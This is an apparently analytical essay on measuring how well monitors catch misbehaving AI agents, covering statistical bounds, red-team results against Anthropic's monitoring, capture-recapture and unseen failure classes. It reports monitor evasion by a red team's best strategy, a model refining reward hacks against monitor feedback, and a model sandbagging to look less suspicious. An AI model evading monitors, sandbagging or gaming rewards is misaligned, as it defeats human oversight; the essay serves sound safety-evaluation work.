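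Finally, the developer must not stop testing because the result looks good. Suppose a team plans 299 tests, sees a miss, and adds tests until the bound falls below 1%. It could stop at 473 tests with one miss, 628 with two or 773 with three. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing at 299 tests, but about an 11% chance of passing either there or at one of the three later points. The bound is therefore too low more often than the stated confidence allows. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-event bound to a detector of AI-written text, requires a sample size fixed in advance and notes that stopping in response to results requires a separate, sequential method.

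### Three hundred attacks from ten templates

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet, because inventing 300 different attacks takes a lot of work. A team may instead write 10 templates and have an AI model produce 30 variants of each. If the monitor detects one variant, it will often detect the other 29 for the same reason.

The within-template correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly the results go together. It is 0 if the variants of a template are as independent as unrelated attacks, and 1 if the monitor always catches all of them or none. With *m* variants per template, the usual correction divides the number of tests by the design effect, 1+(*m*−1)*ρ*. For *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.5,

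$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+29\times 0.5}=\frac{300}{15.5}\approx 19.4, \qquad U = 1-0.05^{1/19.4}\approx 14\%$$

The 300 attacks count as about 19 independent tests, and the bound after a clean run rises from 1% to about 14%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 7.4% here, but this lower figure depends on the shape of the distribution. If 26% of possible templates instead got past the monitor 57% of the time and the rest never did, the correlation would again be about 0.5 and the overall miss rate about 15%, but ten randomly chosen templates would produce no misses about 5% of the time. Unless the developer has evidence about the shape, 14% is more defensible.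 If the correlation were 1, the test would amount to ten independent attacks, with a bound of 26%.

A developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every result is the same. The developer has to estimate it some other way, perhaps from an earlier version of the monitor that missed some of the attacks, or else assume a high value. The clustered standard errors that Miller (2024) recommends for related test questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* have the same problem. They work well when there are many errors to compare. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, they were about three times the ordinary standard errors, which means the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With no misses, however, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero.

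Adding variants of the same template quickly stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, ten templates can't give more information than 20 independent tests, however many variants each one has. By the same approximation, a bound below 1% needs at least 150 templates. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on new kinds of attack rather than on rewording old ones.

Repeated runs of one attack are related in the same way, so a report has to define what it counts as a test. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes sampling five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. It reports that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The sample size for that result is the 328 prompts, not the 1,640 responses. By Kaur's count, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial.

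### The threshold in the test and the threshold in use

Most monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. A developer can make almost any monitor look good in a test that contains only attacks by setting the threshold low enough. Whether the developer can use that threshold depends on how many flags its staff can review.

Suppose a company's monitor checks 200,000 agent sessions a day, and the company's reviewers can read 500 flagged sessions a day. At a low threshold, the monitor catches all 300 independent planted attacks, and the company calculates an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. But the monitor also flags 2% of harmless sessions, or about 4,000 a day, which is eight times what the reviewers can read.

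To bring the number down to 500, the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.25% of harmless sessions. At this setting it misses 45 of the 300 attacks, a measured miss rate of 15% with an upper bound of about 19%. The safety case should report these figures instead of the 1% bound, which is correct only for a threshold the company doesn't use.

Keeping the low threshold and reviewing a random eighth of the flags would be worse. Almost every failure would raise a flag, but only about 12.5% of those flags would reach a person, compared with about 85% at the higher threshold. In the formula for the end-to-end catch rate, the second factor would be high but the third would be very low. A second automated filter might do better than random selection, but it will also discard some correct flags, so the developer has to run the planted attacks through both stages.

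Even at the higher threshold, the reviewers have a difficult job. If two real failures occur each day, the monitor flags 1.7 of them on average, along with about 500 false alarms. Only about one flag in 300 is then real, and a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an alarm system's value depends on both its missed and false alarms, and on the training of the people who respond.

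The false-alarm rate has to be tested separately, on harmless sessions. By the zero-event formula, 2,995 such sessions without a flag are needed to show that the rate is below 0.1%. At this company, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 false alarms a day. Ordinary sessions are plentiful, so the main work is checking that the sampled ones are harmless.

### Does the limit on proving very low failure rates apply?

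Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the reliability required of the most critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this requirement would take about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from their 50:50 result, under which someone with no prior evidence must observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

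The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, though the numbers are less extreme. Strigini cites a RAND calculation in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

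A claim of "misses under 1%" is far from this limit. It needs 299 independent tests with no misses, and seven of the eight public AI safety test suites that Kaur examined contain at least that many prompts. Butler and Finelli's objection concerns failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and they accept that experiments can measure lower reliability. They also note that someone has to judge whether each output is correct, which can make a test slower than real operation. A tester who plants an attack already knows that the monitor should flag it.

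Broader or stricter claims need more tests. Separate 1% claims for 20 failure classes would take 5,980 clean tests in all. Having 95% confidence that all 20 claims are true together would take 597 tests per class, or 11,940 in all, with the same kind of correction that *ShiftGuard* uses. A 0.1% claim for one class needs 2,995 independent tests, or about 1,500 templates if the within-template correlation is 0.5. A well-funded developer could probably run this many tests, but it would struggle to keep inventing attacks that differ enough to count separately.

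The 1993 limit does apply when a developer uses the monitor to support a claim about catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' example sets a target of one in ten million per year. If every missed attempt leads to a catastrophe and every flagged attempt is stopped, a system with a 1% miss rate meets that target only if attempts occur less than once in 100,000 years. No test of the monitor can show that attempts are that rare. If the model made one attempt a year, the miss rate would have to be below one in ten million, and showing that would take about 30 million independent tests without a miss.

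## When are planted attacks and red-teaming an adequate sample?

The binomial bound assumes that a developer draws its test cases at random from the failures that will occur in use. No developer can do this, because it would need a complete list of those failures, including the ones its monitor will miss. Developers instead use planted attacks, red-teaming, or a comparison with failures that someone else has noticed.

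These methods sample different populations of failures. Planted attacks represent what the test's builders could imagine and had time to produce. Red-teaming collects the worst cases that a particular group could find with a given amount of effort. Failures that employees notice or another classifier flags really happened, but they are the ones that were easier to detect.

### The same monitor on different attacks

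Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives results for two versions of the offline monitor that reads both prompts and completions. The older version gave its verdict immediately, and the newer one reasons first. Anthropic tested both on attacks from several sources.

Some of the attacks came from *SHADE Arena*, a public test set in which an agent gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task. In one pair, the main task is to update the spam filters of ten employees, and the side task is to add a rule that deletes notices of unrecognised login attempts. Minimal-LinuxBench is an unpublished test that also involves secret side tasks, and Anthropic considers it closer to its own internal use.

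| What the monitor read | Flagged by older version | Flagged by newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent using extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs in which the agent achieved the side task | 70% | 93% |
| Attacks by humans in an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
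| Internal transcripts picked for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| METR's medium-effort attacks, counted by strategy | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR's best attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer monitor's detection rate is 100%, 93%, 71% or about zero, depending on the source of the attacks. Averaging these rates would not help, because the result would mostly depend on how many attacks from each source Anthropic included.

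The seven transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour are the closest thing in the table to a sample of real failures. The newer monitor caught one fewer of them than the older one, which may well be chance, although it did better on the synthetic transcripts. But two misses in seven are consistent with a miss rate of up to 66%, even if the seven were a random sample, and they probably weren't. Anthropic notes that people had often flagged such transcripts independently of the monitor. "Often" suggests that the monitor had helped to find some of them, and it would probably flag those again.

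The result also depends on the details of the test. On another benchmark, where Anthropic ran 20 attacks three times each, changing only the material around the attack lowered the newer monitor's rate from 87% to 32%. Anthropic considers the setting with the lowest rate less like its own deployment. That may be right, but the claim then depends on a judgment about which setting is realistic.

The definition of a failure can have a similar effect. Anthropic's other offline monitor, which reads only completions, flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealth but only 72% of single synthetic completions. In some of the misses, the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Anthropic would like to catch some of these too, but a developer that counted only completed actions as failures would report a higher rate from the same data.

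Planted attacks are probably easier to detect than real ones in at least one respect. In SHADE-Arena, the agent's instructions contain the secret side task, and Anthropic points out that this may make the agent more likely to mention it. A model with its own hidden goal would not have that goal written in its instructions. When Anthropic removed direct discussion of the side task from the agent's reasoning, the completion-only monitor still flagged 97% of the conversations. That result is reassuring about direct mentions of the task, but planted attacks may contain other clues that the researchers did not think to remove.

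### What GovAI found missing

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders cannot tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published how effective either company's offline monitoring is overall. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI argues that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

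GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- the fraction of planted attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review;
- the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making planted attacks similar to those a misaligned model might carry out, because otherwise the figures for review and escalation are uninformative.

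Anthropic's April document contains one figure for the step from flag to human review. The company inserted the five transcripts from its internal red-teaming exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. This is the right kind of test, but the sample is tiny, and one loss in five is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 66%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter behind its completion-only monitor, and it did no end-to-end red-teaming with adversarially generated transcripts.

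Real incidents suggest that, for some failure classes, the pipeline can fail to surface a large share of what the monitor flags. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline surfaced neither, probably because its second stage emphasises pathways Anthropic considers high-risk. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's deployment, along with some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

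These sources contain no published escalation rate for either company, and the delay before detection is known mainly from failures. Casar's office wrote that the earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months. The January incident that Anthropic discovered in August went undetected for about seven months. A developer can measure this delay without waiting for an incident by recording when it plants an attack and when a reviewer raises the alarm.

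### Forty matches out of forty

OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has the advantage of using real failures rather than invented ones. Suppose, for illustration, that employees had reported 40 cases and the monitor had flagged them all. If those cases were a random sample of all failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be about 7.2%, so the monitor could still be missing about one failure in 14. The sample is also unlikely to be random, because employees are much more likely to report an agent that deletes the wrong folder than one that quietly weakens a test.

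Comparing what two detectors catch can in principle show how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

For failures, let *M* be the number that the monitor finds, *n* the number that employees find, and *m* the number that both find. The share of the employees' cases that the monitor also found, *m/n*, serves as an estimate of the monitor's detection rate, *M/N*, where *N* is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives

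$$\hat N = \frac{M\,n}{m}$$

If the monitor finds 80 failures, employees find 40, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 107. The two lists together contain 90 different failures, so about 17 are on neither list. The monitor's estimated detection rate is 75%.

The method requires that an employee's chance of noticing a failure be unrelated to the monitor's chance of flagging it. For example, a company's agents might commit 1,000 failures in a year, 400 of them obvious and 600 subtle. The monitor flags all the obvious failures and half of the subtle ones, so it catches 700 and misses 300. Employees report 40 failures, all obvious, and the monitor has flagged every one of them. The formula therefore estimates a total of 700 × 40 / 40 = 700 failures, and the company wrongly concludes that its monitor missed none.

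Collecting more reports of the same kind would increase confidence in the conclusion without making it more accurate. If employees reported all 400 obvious failures, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to about 0.7%, while the true miss rate would still be 30%. Reports can also make the monitor look worse than it is. Employees may mostly notice damage to their own files, which a monitor can overlook if the command that caused it seemed routine. The monitor would then catch few of the failures they report, even if it is good at catching others.

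Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two scans for unauthorised access to outside systems. The first found three incidents, and a much wider one found the same three and one more. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents remained to be found. But even under random sampling, finding all four known incidents is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53% for the wider scan, at 95% confidence. All four incidents also came from evaluations that the same partner had built, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are closer to one independent observation than to four.

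Disagreement between detectors can be more informative than agreement. Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code only under particular conditions. The company's alignment audit, a set of tests run before release, missed the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. One case is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that monitoring can catch a problem that the audit misses.

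### One classifier as the measure of another

A developer can also use a stronger classifier, instead of employees, to check a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a technique that detects misuse by users. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. The stronger classifier is made by prompting a model. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessments catch 78% of the cases this classifier marks as potentially harmful and 94% of those it gives high priority.

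These percentages measure recall against the stronger classifier, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, which is about 62% of the total. It also catches an unknown part of the 20% that the classifier missed, so its true detection rate lies between 62% and 82%. If the classifier raises false alarms, some of the conversations that self-assessment appears to miss were harmless.

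Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The comparison is still useful for engineering, because a check that reproduces most of another's verdicts with fewer resources is worth having. A safety case that cites the 78% should name the classifier. The figure also covers only misuse, so it does not transfer to an agent that misbehaves on its own initiative.

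Having people read a random sample of transcripts, flagged or not, would avoid much of this problem, because obvious failures would be no more likely to enter the sample than subtle ones. Anthropic did some of this for its training monitor and automated behaviour tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They did not see many important misses, but Anthropic gives no miss rate.

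This is difficult because failures are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a failure and the monitor misses 20% of them, human reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged transcripts to expect to find one miss, and about 150,000 for a 95% chance of finding any. They could read fewer by sampling more heavily from transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold, as long as they correct for this in the estimate and still read some with very low scores. Even then, they will not count a miss if they cannot recognise the failure themselves.

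### What a red team's success rate measures

A red team spends its time where it expects to succeed, rather than sampling failures fairly. This makes it useful, but it also means that its success rate doesn't measure how often failures would occur in deployment.

A METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's offline monitoring. Of ten medium-effort strategies, five largely failed to get past the older monitor. That proportion depends on which attacks the red-teamer chose to write, so it doesn't mean the monitor would miss half of all real attacks. If the red-teamer had abandoned the weak strategies early and written twenty versions of the best one, nearly every attempt would have succeeded against the same monitor.

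How often each attack strategy appears in deployment depends on what the model would choose to do. Suppose a share *q* of the model's attacks use a strategy the monitor never detects, and the monitor flags 95% of the others. The overall detection rate is then 0.95(1−*q*), which is 94% if *q* is 1%, 48% if *q* is one half, and zero if the model always uses the undetectable strategy. The red team can establish that such a strategy exists, but its records contain no information about *q*.

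An average over test tasks has the same weakness. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length on SHADE-Arena, it completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic then told the model to attempt only tasks where it was confident of going unnoticed. With the best prompt, it attempted a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success on Minimal-LinuxBench, so the result may be a coincidence. It still illustrates how much the rate could change if the attacker, rather than the tester, chooses the tasks.

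One confirmed evasion proves that the monitor doesn't catch every attack of that kind. A search that finds no evasions proves much less, because the red team may have had too little time, skill or access, or tried too few kinds of attack.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows that red-teaming results depend on the attacker's effort and access. Anthropic's training monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks (ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended) often enough to rate them as severe issues. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview try to make reliably detected hacks harder to notice. With one attempt per hack, the model brought none of them below the severe threshold. With up to 50 attempts per hack and feedback from the monitor, it succeeded with about 40%.

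METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which measured how easily monitors catch agents, names two important limitations. Its set of tasks was small and not diverse, and it lacked elicitation, meaning effort to get the best performance out of the agents and monitors. The researchers found no convincing link between how long a task takes a human and how easy it is to monitor, but they attribute this to their setup and did not conclude that no link exists. Developers should be equally cautious when a red team finds nothing, since its attempts may also have lacked skill or variety.

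### Does an able red team set a bound on the model?

There is a way to use red-teaming that avoids guessing what the model would choose. Suppose that the red team can find every attack that the model could find. Write *d(a)* for the detection rate on attack *a*, *R* for the attacks within the red team's reach, and *A* for those within the model's. Then

$$A \subseteq R \quad\Rightarrow\quad \min_{a\in R} d(a) \le \min_{a\in A} d(a)$$

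The monitor does at least as well against the model's best attack as against the red team's best. If it flags the red team's best attack 90% of the time, it should flag at least 90% of the model's attacks, however cleverly the model chooses them. This bound suits a control argument. It uses the red team's best attack rather than its average one, and assumes the team found that attack in the time available.

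Human red-teamers have some advantages that help justify the premise. They can try again after a failure, and the developer can show them the monitor's verdicts and documentation. An agent at work may get only one attempt and never learn whether anyone noticed. A team with these advantages might set a valid bound even for a somewhat more skilled model. But the margin shrinks as models improve, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity.

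For Anthropic's monitor, this argument gives a lower bound of about zero on the detection rate, because the monitor almost never flagged METR's best strategy. Anthropic still estimates that the detection rate on individual transcripts is high for most kinds of risk, arguing that the model is less able than the red team. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, the model did not name them. Anthropic also sorted attacks written by a model into 15 groups by how much that model knew about the best strategy, and reports a detection score of 14 out of 15.

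This is a reasonable argument about a particular model, but it supports the more limited claim that the detection rate is high if the model lacks the red team's knowledge and cannot work it out. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies significantly on "security by obscurity" and would work less well against a model whose training data contained detailed instructions. The claim therefore needs separate evidence about the model's knowledge, and it can become false even if the monitor doesn't change.

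Much of that evidence comes from asking the model to do its best, but a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently than it would in use. It may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). If the model writes poor attacks to seem harmless, they will be easier to detect than the ones it would use in earnest. The same problem affects any plan to replace human red-teamers with the model once it surpasses them.

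Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview can probably tell that its secret side tasks are evaluations. In a separate test of research skills, the model had several unfairly good solutions available and deliberately submitted a worse one to appear less suspicious. This is a single transcript, but it shows that the model can intentionally lower its own score.

Some evidence suggests that the model's scores reflect its real ability. A variant with fewer refusals was no better at completing SHADE-Arena side tasks unnoticed, and optimising the prompt did not significantly help either. These two tests mainly rule out reluctance and poor instructions, and are weaker evidence against strategic underperformance (sandbagging). Scores on the side tasks also follow a plausible trend across model generations, which would be difficult for a model to imitate on purpose. Training the model specifically on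 such tasks might bring out hidden ability, but Anthropic warns that simple versions of this training, such as training directly against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, would exaggerate that ability. Anthropic considers sandbagging unlikely but does not rule it out.

Developers can also reduce evaluation awareness directly. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to the model's awareness of being tested. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. A developer could apply the same method when a model writes attacks for a monitor test and, if the detection rate falls, should use the lower rate. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence about the effect of awareness, because the method may not remove all of it.

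### When the search has been good enough

To let others judge whether a red-teaming exercise was adequate, a developer should record how many people searched, for how long, with what access, and what counted as a success. No number of hours is enough by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic study of classifiers that block harmful answers, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack elicited answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Because the paper states this criterion, readers can see that an attack that worked on seven questions would have counted as a failure. The result therefore supports a claim about universal attacks but provides little evidence about narrower ones.

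The effort must also cover every failure class that the claim names. A team could spend 300 hours on agents that steal files and ten on agents that tamper with evaluations, and reporting only the total of 310 hours would hide the difference. The later filters also need to be tested on every class. Nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's five planted transcripts that the second stage would discard the mass deletions.

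Capture–recapture works for gaps as well as for failures, so two independent teams can estimate how many gaps remain, which one team cannot do alone. If each team finds ten gaps and eight are the same, the estimated total is 12.5, of which the teams have found 12. If only two are the same, the estimate is 50, and 32 remain. Both teams will tend to find the easy gaps first, so these totals are probably too low. A small overlap therefore strongly suggests that many gaps remain, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few do. At Anthropic, the METR red-teamer found several new vulnerabilities, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. That is encouraging about severity, although it also shows that Anthropic's own list was incomplete.

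A red team's independence depends on the terms of its work as well as on who employs it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state their terms at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. A red-team report should also disclose its terms, because an outside team that saw only what the developer chose to show it may miss the same problems the developer missed.

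A falling rate of new finds is a further sign that a search is nearing its limit. Suppose that a team finds six new gaps in its first week, three in its second and one in its third. Another team finds three every week and stops because its contract ends. The first team's result is better evidence that few gaps of the kind it was looking for remain, even though both teams worked for three weeks. The fall means less if the team worked fewer hours in the last week or kept trying variations on one idea. Bringing in a new team is a good way to find out. If it discovers five gaps in its first few days, the earlier decline showed only that the old team had run out of ideas. (Estimating the number of unseen kinds of failure from such counts requires further assumptions.)

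Finally, after fixing the gaps, the developer has to retest with new attacks as well as the old ones. When Anthropic moved to the monitor that reasons first, the score on METR's medium-effort strategies rose from 5 to 7.5 out of 10. The improvement is probably real, because the red-teamer hadn't tuned the attacks that stopped working against either version. But most of the tuning was against the older monitor, and three weeks spent attacking the newer one might have found different gaps. Anthropic also regularly updates the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. By August the monitor itself ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6, so the April detection rates are for a system that the company had already replaced.

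## Can a claim cover kinds of failure that nobody has listed?

A failure can be new in two ways. It can be a new instance of a failure class on the developer's list, as when an agent tampers with an evaluation using a trick nobody has seen before, or it can belong to no class on the list.

Suppose a monitor has flagged 297 of 300 varied attempts to tamper with evaluations. That is good evidence that it will flag the next attempt at tampering, but very weak evidence that it will flag agents that leave hidden messages for other agents, because the signs are different. A hidden message might appear as an odd comment in a file rather than an altered score.

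Let *u* be the share of failures that belong to unlisted classes, *d_L* the detection rate on listed classes and *d_U* the detection rate on unlisted ones. The overall detection rate is then

$$D = (1-u)\,d_L + u\,d_U$$

Planted attacks provide evidence only about *d_L*. To claim anything about *D*, a developer also needs evidence about *u* and *d_U*, or an argument that doesn't depend on the classes.

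### Estimating the share of failures in unseen classes

The standard estimate of *u* comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a developer has sorted *n* failures into classes, and *f*₁ of those classes are singletons, meaning they have occurred exactly once. If we remove one failure at random, its class will be missing from the rest only if that class was a singleton, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. The next failure is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so its chance of belonging to an unseen class is also about *f*₁/*n*.

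The algebra confirms this. If failures are independent and each belongs to class *k* with probability *p_k*, then class *k* is still unseen after *n* failures with probability (1−*p_k*)^*n*. The total probability of all unseen classes, called the missing mass *M_n*, has the expected value

$$E[M_n]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

Class *k* occurs exactly once with probability *np_k*(1−*p_k*)^(*n*−1). Adding up over the classes and dividing by *n* gives

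$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1−*p_k* in each term. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*.

With 500 failures and 12 singletons, the estimate is 12/500, or 2.4%. The average error is at most 0.2 percentage points, but the error in any one sample can be much larger. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derived a confidence interval for the missing mass, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a later version that holds for any set of class probabilities. With probability at least 1−*δ*,

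$$M_n \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the second term is 22.6 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 25%. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 255,000 failures.

A developer can get a tighter bound by fixing the list partway through. Suppose it bases the list on the first 250 failures, and 10 of the next 250 belong to classes not on it. The exact binomial method then gives an upper bound of 6.7% on the share of failures outside the original list. Adding the new classes can only reduce that share, so the bound also holds for the longer list.

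These bounds limit the error in percentage points, but not relative to the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can ensure a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. An estimate of 2.4% could therefore be several times too high or too low.

### The same estimate in software testing

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records any crashes. If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, the tester still wants to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology, treating each input as a captured animal and each path through the program's code as a species. A crashing run counts as a different species from a harmless run on the same path, so any first crash would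 be a new species. The chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested an image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen below one in a million. The fuzzer ran for a week without finding a crash.

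Böhme also estimates the number of unseen species as roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For a developer with 12 classes seen once and six seen twice, the formula gives an estimate of 12 unseen classes. Such estimates can be unstable. Böhme's figures imply that the estimated total number of paths fell from about 6,370 after 12 hours to 5,408 after a week.

A developer could apply the same method to an agent by sorting all its sampled tasks into kinds, including the harmless ones. If 200 of 100,000 tasks were each the only one of their kind, the next task would have about a 0.2% chance of being a new kind, and at most that chance of containing a new kind of failure. But if only one task in 10,000 contains a failure, 0.2% is 20 times the failure rate, so the limit doesn't constrain *u*. Sorting is also much harder than in fuzzing, where software can recognise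 a crash automatically. A person or an AI model sorting an agent's tasks may mistake sabotage for a routine edit.

One task can also contain several failures. Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the usual estimate can then be far too high. In their example, the first run of a program reaches 23 pieces of code, which gives an estimated probability of 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. If 500 faulty tasks contained 12 singleton classes, all in four tasks, this method would lower the estimate from 2.4% to 0.8%.

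Underestimating the remaining risk can make an unsafe system look safe, while overestimating it wastes testing time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer learns. A tester might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates imply. Böhme's 2018 experiments, which found reasonably low bias with a fuzzer of this type, were therefore too encouraging.

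*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain, partly because testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause. This conflicts less than it seems to with Böhme's main estimate, which concerns the next input from a particular fuzzer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this limit explicitly. For example, if a bug in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate does not include that bug. Likewise, tests of an agent without internet access can't provide an estimate for failures that require internet access.

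### Why AI failures break the assumptions

The most serious problem is that a developer can count only the failures it has detected. The 2.4% is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next *detected* failure will belong to an unseen class. Suppose 30% of all failures belong to classes that neither the monitor nor any person notices. The log would look the same, but the true share of failures in unseen classes would be about 32% (the hidden 30%, plus 2.4% of the remaining 70%). Collecting more failures in the same way would not correct this.

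The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into classes. Suppose the 12 singletons include "edits the timing script" and "edits the scoring script". Merging them into "edits a test script" creates a class with two members, so neither is a singleton any more. The developer could reduce the estimate to zero by merging all 12 into four classes of three, without learning anything. The developer should therefore fix the class definitions before counting. A useful class is narrow enough that detecting some of its members is good evidence that the monitor would detect the others.

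Failures often come in bursts, which violates the assumption of independence. If a faulty tool causes eight failures of a new class in one weekend, that class is never a singleton. Anthropic's four known cases of unauthorised access, which involved the same kind of misconfiguration, would appear in a log as one class with four members. A log full of such bursts contains few singletons, so the estimate comes out too low.

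The model also changes. A new version may have abilities that make new kinds of failure possible, and the old log contains no information about them. Even successful repairs increase *u*. Suppose retraining eliminates 90% of failures in the known classes, while failures in the unseen classes continue as before. The unseen classes' share, *u*, rises from 2.4% to about 20%. The system is much safer, but the monitor now needs to be better at detecting unfamiliar failures.

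The Good–Turing estimate is not valid against an adversary, because it assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the previous ones. A model trying to avoid detection would choose a kind of failure that the monitor doesn't cover. The estimate can therefore support a claim about accidents and habitual shortcuts in one version of a model, but not a control argument, which must hold even if the model is trying to evade the monitor.

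### Tuning on some classes and testing on others

A withheld-class test provides evidence about *d_U*, the detection rate on unlisted classes. The developer takes a list of, say, 20 failure classes and sets one aside. It writes the monitor's instructions, chooses the examples and sets the threshold using the other 19, then tests the monitor on the withheld class. It repeats this for each class. The later filters also need to be tuned without the withheld class, because a filter tuned on all 20 could recognise it.

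Suppose the monitor detects 96% of attacks from classes it was tuned on and 61% of those from withheld classes. The table combines these rates with the 2.4% estimate and the 25% upper bound for *u* from the 500 failures.

| Share of failures in unlisted classes | Overall rate if the monitor detects none of them | Overall rate if it detects 61% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 87.3% |

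If unlisted classes of failure are rare, the monitor's performance on them hardly affects its average performance. The average can therefore be high even if the monitor misses an unlisted class that could cause a catastrophe.

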